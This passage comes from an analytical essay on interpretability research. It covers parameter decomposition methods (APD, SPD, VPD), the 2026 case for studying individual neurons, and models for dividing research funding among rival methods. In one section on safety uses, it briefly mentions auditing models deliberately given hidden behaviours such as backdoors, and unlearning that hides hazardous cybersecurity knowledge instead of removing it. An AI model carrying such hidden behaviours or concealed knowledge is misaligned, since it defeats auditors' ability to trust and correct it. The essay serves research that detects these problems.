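where each P is as long as θ but does only a small part of the network's work. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, any one input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible. Suppose that one component stores the fact that the sky is blue. Removing it should change the output when the network uses that fact, and make no difference on other inputs.

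A part in parameter decomposition is an operation the network performs on its activations, whereas a part in a feature dictionary is a direction in those activations, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The simplest such operation is a rank-one matrix, u vᵀ, which measures how far an activation x points along v and outputs that much of u, or (v · x) u. A transcoder latent also reads one direction and writes another, but through an encoder that the original network doesn't have.

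Braun and colleagues hoped to avoid several problems with SAEs. One is that larger dictionaries keep splitting broad latents into narrower ones. If a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, a transcoder for that layer can keep getting sparser by adding latents for narrower kinds of input. Braun and colleagues argue that a parameter decomposition can't do this, because with the extra components it would no longer add up to the matrix.

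Braun and colleagues also wanted to explain why some latents resemble each other. For example, the latent for Einstein resembles those for physics and for German things. They suspect that the network applies the same physics-related operations to every activation with a physics part. If so, a list of the network's operations would explain the resemblance.

### The first version

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method in the January 2025 paper, starts with random components. For each batch of inputs, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with the sum of only the highest-scoring components as its weights, and adjusts those components so that the output matches the original network's. Two further terms in the loss make the full set of components add up to the original network's weights, θ, and penalise complicated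 components.

The team tested APD on toy networks whose correct decomposition they thought they knew. The simplest squeezes five input features through two numbers and then rebuilds them:

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ W x + b)

Here W has two rows and five columns. When only the third feature is present, only the third column of W matters, so the correct decomposition has five components, one for each column. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, gives at most two. APD found all five, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, although its columns were about 11% too short.

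In a harder test, a network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each function used several neurons and each neuron helped compute several functions. APD found a component for each function. It did so again, but with more errors, when the team split the neurons between two layers.

APD was impractical for larger models. Every component has as many parameters as the whole network, so 10,000 components for an 8-billion-parameter model would take up 160 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The user also has to choose in advance how many components to keep, and a poor choice gives the wrong components.

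### Random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) solved the memory problem by using rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it needs only 8,192 numbers. Researchers can group the subcomponents into larger components afterwards.

The new method, SPD, also replaced the gradient estimates. Small helper networks predict how much the current input needs each subcomponent, as a number g between 0 (not at all) and 1 (fully). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

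m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between off and on. The masked network must still give the original output, and a penalty on g pushes the helpers to mark as few subcomponents as possible as needed.

The method randomly masks the components an input doesn't need instead of switching them all off. If they were all switched off, training could produce a separate component for every example, each of which reproduces the right output when the others are off. Such a lookup table would not explain how the network works. Random masks prevent this because the components for other examples would be partly on and would spoil the output.

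On the five-feature network, SPD matched the directions of the true columns almost perfectly and their lengths to within 1%. It also handled a three-layer network that had been too difficult for APD.

SPD also produced a different result for the network with 50 neurons. APD had split the matrix that carries the neurons' output into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that always act together, so the matrix is a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because of a badly chosen setting, and admit that they were originally unsure of the right answer. SPD also wrongly splits the block into about 100 pieces when the penalty on g is too high, but the reconstruction error then rises, which gives the user some warning.

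### A small language model

The group extended its method to a complete language model in April 2026. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and split 24 of its weight matrices into subcomponents, leaving out only those that convert tokens to activations and back. About 10,000 of the initial 38,912 subcomponents ended up in use, and the model needs an average of 205 to process a token.

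Their method, VPD, adds adversarial training to SPD. Random masks test only typical combinations, so VPD also searches for the values of r that most damage the model's predictions and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. Without this step, the team could find masks that made the predictions worse than random guesses. VPD also penalises subcomponents that are needed for many inputs, because a single subcomponent can otherwise combine two unrelated computations.

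With only the needed subcomponents switched on, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training. OpenAI's comparable figure for GPT-4 was 10%, with an SAE at only one layer. VPD replaced nearly the whole model at once, which is impressive, but the two models are too different to conclude more than that VPD's result is respectable.

The best evidence for VPD concerns splitting. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual amount, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). Transcoders used nearly all their latents at every size.

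VPD can also decompose attention, which Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku hold fixed. In the second layer, one pair of subcomponents makes the model attend to the most recent tokens. The pair works across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would show only part of it. Removing one of the two greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect.

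The comparison with transcoders is less clear. For a given number of active parts, VPD gave better predictions than transcoders trained the usual way, each to match a single layer. When the team instead trained transcoders on the model's final output, as VPD is, the best of them beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for. These transcoders did very badly under other conditions, such as when each one received activations that earlier ones had altered. In one such test, their prediction loss rose by around 3, compared with about 0.4 for VPD. They had apparently learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of copying what each layer does.

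The team also edited the model by hand, changing the output of a single subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method with 947 examples had fewer side effects. The team had chosen this task because a few subcomponents handled emoticons and little else, so other edits would probably be harder.

### Compute and settings

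Based on its published dimensions, VPD's helper network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. The decomposition used 13 billion tokens, and each training step ran the masked model about four times. Altogether, the decomposition took roughly 10²⁰ operations, five times as many as training the language model.

This is still cheap because the model is so small. On an H100 running at half its peak speed, it would take under 60 hours and cost about $170, though small models seldom reach that speed. If every part grew in proportion to the model and the amount of text stayed the same, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 6,800 hours, or $20,000, which is close to the earlier estimate for training 432 SAEs on a model of that size. The weights, corrections and running averages would fill the memory of about 16 80-gigabyte chips, so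 the job would also need engineers who can split it across chips.

Failed runs could easily use more compute than the successful one. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model, three of them extensively. They also expect that deeper models may need more adversarial steps, which would increase the compute needed for every run.

### No answer key

Nobody knows the right decomposition of a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect checks. One check uses an adversary that searches for harmful masks. After 20 search steps, the divergence between the masked and original predictions was 0.83 (identical predictions would give 0). After 320 steps it was 40, so subcomponents marked as unneeded could still badly distort the output.

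But perfect resistance might be the wrong goal. Under superposition, each inactive part of a network adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels out. An adversary can keep the parts whose noise points in the same direction and remove the rest, so that many small errors add up to a large one. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance is enough. They suggest requiring it only for the changes that people would realistically make to a model.

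Another check is to repeat the training with a different random seed. The table shows the average similarity between each part and its closest match in another run:

| What the runs compare | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| Single-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.44 |
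| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.35 |

VPD is less repeatable across training runs than ordinary transcoders, even though unstable latents are a common complaint about SAEs. The cause may be training on the final output, since transcoders trained that way are no more repeatable than VPD. Each run of VPD uses about the same number of subcomponents, but not the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. That may be true, but it weakens the original hope of finding the network's own mechanisms.

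### A version from Florida

A group at the University of Florida has tried the approach on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest being the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. They also split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components.

They compared their own method with VPD by asking a language model to find the odd one out among five passages, four on which a component was active and one on which it wasn't. Guessing gives a score of 0.20.

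| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were no easier to recognise than random ones. This is the most serious negative result for VPD so far, but it comes from a competing team, and VPD needs careful tuning. The Florida team trained on 2 billion tokens, compared with 13 billion in the original work. They also used 36,864 components for a Qwen matrix 4,096 entries wide, about nine per entry, while Bushnaq and colleagues used between one and two per entry for the same kind of matrix. If VPD's own developers ran it on the same matrices, the results would show how much of the gap is due to tuning.

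The Florida method does better partly because it borrows from SAEs. A sparse encoder determines which components are active, and its latents must also reconstruct the model's activations. The components only have to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal need not pass through the rest of the model. Cao and colleagues also dropped VPD's requirements that the components add up to the original weights and withstand masking, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests.

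Their method therefore scales better but gives up much of what made parameter decomposition a rival to SAEs. If activations aren't sparse sums of directions, it could fail along with SAEs. Cao and colleagues' definition of parameter decomposition includes transcoders as a special case.

Other researchers had already worked out which attention heads GPT-2 uses to choose between two names in a sentence, so the Florida team could partly check its results against those findings. It found components that match several steps of that process. Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed the expected attention pattern in one head. This is good evidence for those components, though it covers only a tiny part of what the model does.

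### Who did the work and who paid

Five researchers at Apollo Research developed APD. By June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had Goodfire addresses, but Bushnaq and Braun had done most of the work on SPD while at Apollo.

The 2026 paper on VPD has eight authors. Four were at Goodfire, three were in the MATS mentorship programme, and Linda Linsefors was an independent researcher with a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. One of the MATS participants, Bart Bussmann, had earlier helped to improve SAEs and trained the transcoders for the comparison. For comparison, an estimated 50 to 100 people worked full time on SAEs and related methods in 2025.

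The method has survived a change of employer because the same three people kept working on it, but relying on so few people also makes it fragile. Sharkey co-wrote all five of the earlier papers that Cao and colleagues cite on learning sparse weight components of this kind. If he and his two colleagues lost interest, or Goodfire needed them for other work, few others would have the experience to continue. Goodfire's ties to larger labs add some risk, since a buyer could change Goodfire's priorities.

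However, the group has had some help with its rival method from Anthropic, a large producer of feature dictionaries. In the VPD paper, they thank Anthropic researchers, including Chris Olah, for detailed technical discussions. Olah wrote to them at length about how subcomponents interact.

The group has published its code, the trained 67-million-parameter model and the model's decomposition, along with training records for runs with other seeds and sizes. A website shows the passages on which each subcomponent matters. Outsiders can repeat the main experiment for a few hundred dollars.

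### Why have so few others taken it up?

Missing infrastructure is part of the reason. A researcher studying Gemma or Qwen can download SAEs for every layer in minutes, but the main public VPD decomposition is of a model that nobody uses for anything else. Studying any other model with VPD usually requires training and tuning a new decomposition first.

But the missing tools can't fully explain why researchers stay with SAEs. The Florida group ran VPD on larger models and got poor results. In the developers' own tests, VPD was less repeatable than ordinary transcoders and worse than fine-tuning at editing. A researcher who read these results could reasonably stay with SAEs.

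The method is also young. Anthropic went from training feature dictionaries on a one-layer model to training them on Claude 3 Sonnet in eight months, with far more money and staff. Eight months have passed since the VPD paper, and the slower progress could reflect a harder method, a smaller team or both.

A public decomposition of a popular model such as Gemma 2 2B would help distinguish between these explanations. That model has about 2.6 billion parameters, so by the same scaling as before, one training run would cost about $6,500, plus the cost of tuning. If the developers produced good components and researchers began to use them, the main obstacle would probably have been the lack of a ready-made decomposition. If the components were as hard to interpret as those in the Florida test, even after careful tuning, the problem would be the method itself.

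## The return to individual neurons in 2026

Every language model comes with a ready-made decomposition, its neurons. They need no separate training, and everyone who downloads a model gets the same ones. Mechanistic interpretability began with neurons, but most researchers switched to feature dictionaries because single neurons seemed to make no sense. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in the Anthropic Fellows Program argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

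### Why the field left neurons

The best-known problem neuron, in the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that when Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater had no idea what it did. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable that year, even by its most generous measure.

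In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) add two other reasons. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Facts seemed to be spread over many neurons, so there was often no single neuron to inspect or edit.

Superposition is the idea that a network packs in more features than it has dimensions. If it can do this in many almost equally good ways, then the particular features that share a neuron reveal very little. The field therefore seemed to have no choice but to use SAEs and depend on producers to train them.

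Some people kept working on individual neurons. Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAEs do. They used neurons to trace the steps behind a model's answers, without the transcoders that Anthropic had trained for this.

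### A second look at the image models

Cammarata's 26,000-word essay appeared on 15 October 2026 as a working hypothesis. It attracted attention partly because Cammarata had helped build the case for superposition.

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a group of connections in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a spare combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example. Cammarata thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

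Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99% to 100% were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes gave similar results. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis would instead predict that a smaller network packs unrelated things together.

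This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more information.

Even if a network has no superposition, its neurons may still be the wrong units. *suerposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways in which a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The simplest needs only two neurons and two features. Suppose that the features have the directions

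f₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and f₂ = (1, −1)/√2

The two feature directions are exactly perpendicular, and there are no more features than neurons, so there is no superposition. But both neurons respond to both features, so studying the neurons one by one would confuse a researcher. Direct tests of what neurons do are therefore more useful than the argument about superposition.

### One neuron that adds "John"

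In most current language models, an MLP neuron computes a single number from the activation x:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream. The directions g, u and w stay the same for every token. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is closed, the neuron adds almost nothing. When it is open, the sign of u · x determines whether the neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of w.

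Shone and Dunlap's example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper), but anyone who looked only at the inputs would call the neuron polysemantic. Its gate opens only when u · x is negative, so it always adds −w. An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

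Shone and Dunlap used Anthropic's Jacobian lens to translate neurons' output directions into words and check how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once. This happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

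Those findings partly answer all three of the old objections. However, the 1% figure covers less than it seems to, because a neuron that adds w in some contexts and −w in others could have two unrelated functions without ever performing both at once. The lens also produces only words from the model's vocabulary, so it may miss a second concept that has no word of its own.

For language models, Cammarata also counts the two signs separately, as two "poles" of one neuron. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and the two jobs could be unrelated.

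The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. For instance, Cammarata's Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats. An automated tool found apparently unrelated jobs for a Titanic neuron, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear. The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training as a branch does. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The explanation is plausible, but someone determined to connect two concepts can nearly always find a chain of steps between them. Following a neuron through training is a good safeguard against this, because the steps then have to appear in the right order.

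### Goodfire's three tests

On 10 November, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Cammarata was one of the five authors.

To test sparsity, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts at each step, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

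Next, Tigges and colleagues studied each neuron's role in the network by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

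AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the maximum repair possible with this method. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

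The 73% figure and the written texts are the more convincing results, since random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a hundred, and a judge with the description is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. An auditor who searched a large set of transcripts using descriptions alone would get mostly false alarms.

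### Does sparsity hold up in other models?

Eighteen days later, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

Larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

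In the largest Gemma, which has 62 layers, this comes to about 4,600 neurons per layer for a single token. The SAEs that Google DeepMind recommends for the same model use 30 to 60 latents at a time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to neurons, because an SAE can leave out much more of what the model needs. Still, thousands of neurons per layer are too many for a person to check, even if they count as "sparse" here.

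This doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues, because tracing one answer requires only the neurons that matter for it, while keeping the loss low requires everything that helps with any prediction.

Goodfire's own figure also looks less impressive when it covers the whole model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token. They left untouched a shared expert that is always on. Counting that expert, which has 512 neurons, the share kept is

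(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 18%

The group inneratom-ai found that the model needs 12% of its neurons if they all compete on equal terms. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent neatness came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. The group had not yet run that check on Goodfire's model.

### Neurons against trained tools

Shone and Dunlap's second study tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them, their automatically generated descriptions and the words they add. This method requires no feature dictionary or labelled examples.

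The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's SAEs had similarly performed worse than a linear probe. For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods. A probe is therefore still the better choice for a team that already has labels, but a team without them can start with neurons instead of a dictionary.

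Neurons have another advantage when someone fine-tunes a model. Each neuron keeps its place in the network, so a researcher can compare it directly with the same neuron in the original. A dictionary trained on the original may fit the new version poorly, and a newly trained one will have different latents. Shone and Dunlap used these comparisons on models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, and found that neurons helped an auditor discover the behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

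### What the critics dispute

The reaction to Cammarata's essay was enthusiastic. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), another summary of MIT Technology Review's report. Chris Potts of Stanford University, however, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

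Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he also thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire's November study partly answers Potts, because it tests the hunch with numbers, but it does little to answer Hilton. Even with a description of every neuron, researchers would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine on each token.

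Other critics accept the results but question how far they extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, and asks how well the descriptions work on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron with a clear function in ordinary text might well behave differently on these inputs.

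Linda Linsefors, who worked on parameter decomposition with Goodfire's team, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons (*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026). The need for compression is much greater in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 458,752 neurons each add their own direction to a residual stream of 4,096 entries, or 112 neurons per entry, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much noise.

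If Linsefors is right, neurons could replace transcoders, which describe the MLPs, while SAEs would remain useful on the residual stream. This difference between the MLPs and the residual stream may also help to reconcile two results about SAEs. According to Africa (2026), who summarizes Cammarata's essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. But in Anthropic's smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which describes the residual stream, 82% of latents were at most weakly correlated with any earlier neuron.

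### The cost of describing millions of neurons

Using individual neurons still requires working out what each one does. Llama 3.1 8B already has a full set of automatically generated descriptions, which took about $0.046 of computing per neuron to produce. The table applies that price to other models, along with the lower price of $0.006 used earlier for latents. The neuron counts are calculated from the models' published dimensions.

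| Model | Neurons | At $0.006 each | At $0.046 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 million | $2,800 | $21,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.3 million | $8,000 | $61,000 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5.3 million | $32,000 | $240,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 47 million | $280,000 | $2.2 million |

Describing both poles separately would double these costs. Agents that run experiments on every neuron, as Goodfire's did, probably cost more. Mixture-of-experts models are expensive to describe because they have so many neurons.

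Neurons are still much cheaper than a suite of dictionaries. The 108 SAEs in the earlier example, for a model about the size of Llama 3.1 8B, have 7.1 million latents, about 15 times as many as Llama has neurons. Labelling the latents at $0.006 each costs $42,000, while the chips to train the SAEs cost about $2,300. Most of the saving therefore comes from having fewer things to label. Skipping the training also removes the need for large stores of activations and for engineers who can train dictionaries at scale.

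Using individual neurons also removes the problem of random seeds. Two researchers who discuss neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the same model are certain to mean the same thing, without relying on an organisation's choice of width, sparsity or training text. In that sense, a model's neurons are a reference dictionary produced only by the model's developer.

Someone still has to produce the descriptions, however, and most users will see the descriptions first. The missing "John" shows that a published description can mislead even when the neuron is simple. Descriptions are at least easier to correct than a dictionary, because anyone can add a better one. On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced 8.6 million neurons for nine models and 1.3 million explanations from the community. Even if each explanation covered a different one of these neurons, about 85% would have no community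 explanation.

None of this helps outsiders study closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, because they can access neither the models' neurons nor the activations needed to train an SAE. Shone and Dunlap ran their experiments on open-weight models, although Anthropic funded the work.

### Did neurons need rich backers?

Encouragingly, Goodfire and Anthropic both supported work suggesting that many dictionaries may be unnecessary. OpenAI had considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, and Anthropic is one of the largest producers of dictionaries. Anthropic's support is less surprising because its interpretability team was already moving away from splitting models into components.

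Research on individual neurons doesn't require rich backers. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes about 20 hours of work on the neurons of Gemma 2 2B by someone applying to Nanda's MATS stream. The applicant concluded that a learned sparse dictionary is helpful but not strictly necessary for some kinds of causal analysis. *NeuronScope* (2026) used several cooperating AI agents to describe polysemantic neurons in three open models. Benjamin Breen built a public library of experiments on Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen turns single neurons up or down and records how the model answers "Who are you?"

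These projects lacked attention. Arora and colleagues had published their case for neurons nine months before Cammarata's essay, but the essay started the wide debate. That could be because of Goodfire's money, but Cammarata's history is at least as good an explanation, since a researcher who helped discover the evidence for superposition and then rejected it would probably have attracted attention at any employer.

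Goodfire also backs parameter decomposition, but few outside groups had taken it up seven months after its first result on a language model. By contrast, an outside group had tested neurons in 23 models within seven weeks of Cammarata's essay, and Neuronpedia had added millions of neurons within four weeks, though some of that work may have begun earlier. Since both methods had the same backer, the difference probably has more to do with how easy neurons are to try, because they are already in every open-weight model and existing software can read them.

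## How to divide a budget among rival decompositions

Research on parameter decomposition and research on individual neurons both depended partly on Goodfire, and one start-up may not keep funding rivals to SAEs. A funder who wants them to survive has to decide how much to spend on methods that currently look less promising. Philosophers of science have built simple models of this decision, which also show when it is better to put all researchers on the leading method.

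### Sixty researchers and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that a single chemist has a better chance with crystallography, so they all choose it. Only model building could have worked, so they never find the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if a few had built models.

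Suppose that 60 researchers choose between two methods, A and B, which succeed with these probabilities when n people work on them:

P_A(n) = 0.6 (1 − e^(−n/20))

P_B(n) = 0.3 (1 − e^(−n/20))

A is twice as promising as B, and both have diminishing returns. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − P_A)(1 − P_B)

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of success |
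|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0.570 |
| 48 | 12 | 0.607 |
| 43 | 17 | 0.611 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.610 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.591 |
| 0 | 60 | 0.285 |

The sixtieth researcher on A adds only about 0.15 percentage points to the chance of success. The same person working alone on B would add about 0.6 points, even after allowing for the cases in which A succeeds anyway. The best split is 43 researchers on A and 17 on B, but any split between 48/12 and 40/20 comes within half a point of it.

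Kitcher also claims, more surprisingly, that selfish researchers may find a good split by themselves. Suppose each successful method brings a prize, and everyone who worked on that method has an equal chance of winning it. With all 60 researchers on A, each has a 0.95% chance of a prize, while the first to switch to B would have a 1.46% chance. People keep switching until 48 are on A and 12 are on B, when nobody can gain by moving. A funder who left this split alone would lose less than half a percentage point compared with the best split.

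### A method that needs tools first

The result changes if B needs new tools before anyone can use it. Suppose building them takes five researchers, so that B has no chance with five people or fewer, and above five its chance depends on the number of additional people. A 40/20 split would still give 0.595, compared with 0.570 for leaving everyone on A. But nobody moves, because a researcher who moved to B alone would have no chance of a prize.

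Kitcher's remedy for this kind of trap, a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once, doesn't work here. The best size for such a group is 18, and each member would then have a 0.80% chance of a prize, less than the 0.95% for staying on A. A funder could instead pay five people a salary to build the tools. If the other 55 then chose for themselves, 45 would work on A and 10 on B, and the chance of success would be 0.591.

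Parameter decomposition is in roughly this position, with no ready-made decomposition of a popular model. The example also shows that such tools are worth building only if they take little enough work. If they took the work of 12 researchers instead of five, even the best split would do slightly worse than leaving everyone on A.

### Two methods with one assumption

Kitcher simplifies the algebra by assuming that the two methods can't both succeed, which makes diversity look especially valuable. The opposite case is more relevant to feature dictionaries, because SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders share an assumption and may all fail together.

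To add this to the example, let q be the chance that the shared assumption is true. Keep each method's own chance of success the same as before, and suppose that both fail if the assumption is false. If it is true, the methods succeed independently with probabilities P_A/q and P_B/q, so the chance of at least one success is

P = P_A + P_B − P_A P_B / q

| Relation between A and B | Best split | Chance of success | Gain over all on A |
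|---|---|---|---|
| They can't both succeed | 37/23 | 0.711 | 0.141 |
| Independent | 43/17 | 0.611 | 0.041 |
| Shared assumption, q = 0.8 | 46/14 | 0.589 | 0.019 |
| Shared assumption, q = 0.7 | 51/9 | 0.576 | 0.006 |
| Shared assumption, q = 0.6 | 60/0 | 0.570 | None |

With q = 0.7, the earlier 40/20 split does slightly worse than leaving everyone on A. A funder would then do better to support a weaker method that doesn't share the assumption. If B's maximum chance were only 0.2 but independent of A's, the best split would give 0.587, compared with 0.576 for the stronger but related method.

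A funder who already supports SAEs gains little diversity by also funding work on a new rule for selecting latents. Research on parameter decomposition or individual neurons is a better candidate, because neither approach requires activations to be sparse sums of learned directions. The University of Florida's version of parameter decomposition is a less clear case, since it borrows from SAEs.

### Settling too early

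The researchers in Kitcher's model know each method's chances of success from the start, but real researchers have to learn them by trying the methods. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a 2007 paper by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, studies how this learning can go wrong.

In Zollman's model, each researcher repeatedly chooses between two options, such as an old drug that works half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Researchers always use the drug they think is better, and they learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If the new drug is better but happens to do badly in early trials, everyone may give it up, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that groups were more often right when their members saw fewer of one another's results, because misleading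 early results influenced fewer people, but these groups also took longer to agree.

Something similar happened with stomach ulcers. After a large 1954 study found no bacteria living in the stomach, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and did not take it up again for about 30 years. The study had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly.

Limiting communication helps less when the better option is easier to identify, so Zollman's result is not a reason for researchers to share less. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2016) reran his model with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's version, the better option worked 50.1% of the time and the other 50%, which makes the two very hard to tell apart. With six researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of limited communication fell to about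 two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and to practically nothing at 53%.

Larger groups also benefited less from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, a fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12% of the time, compared with 100% for a group in which each person heard from only two others. But the connected group took an average of 20 rounds, while the other took 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that adding people or data is always a better remedy than cutting communication.

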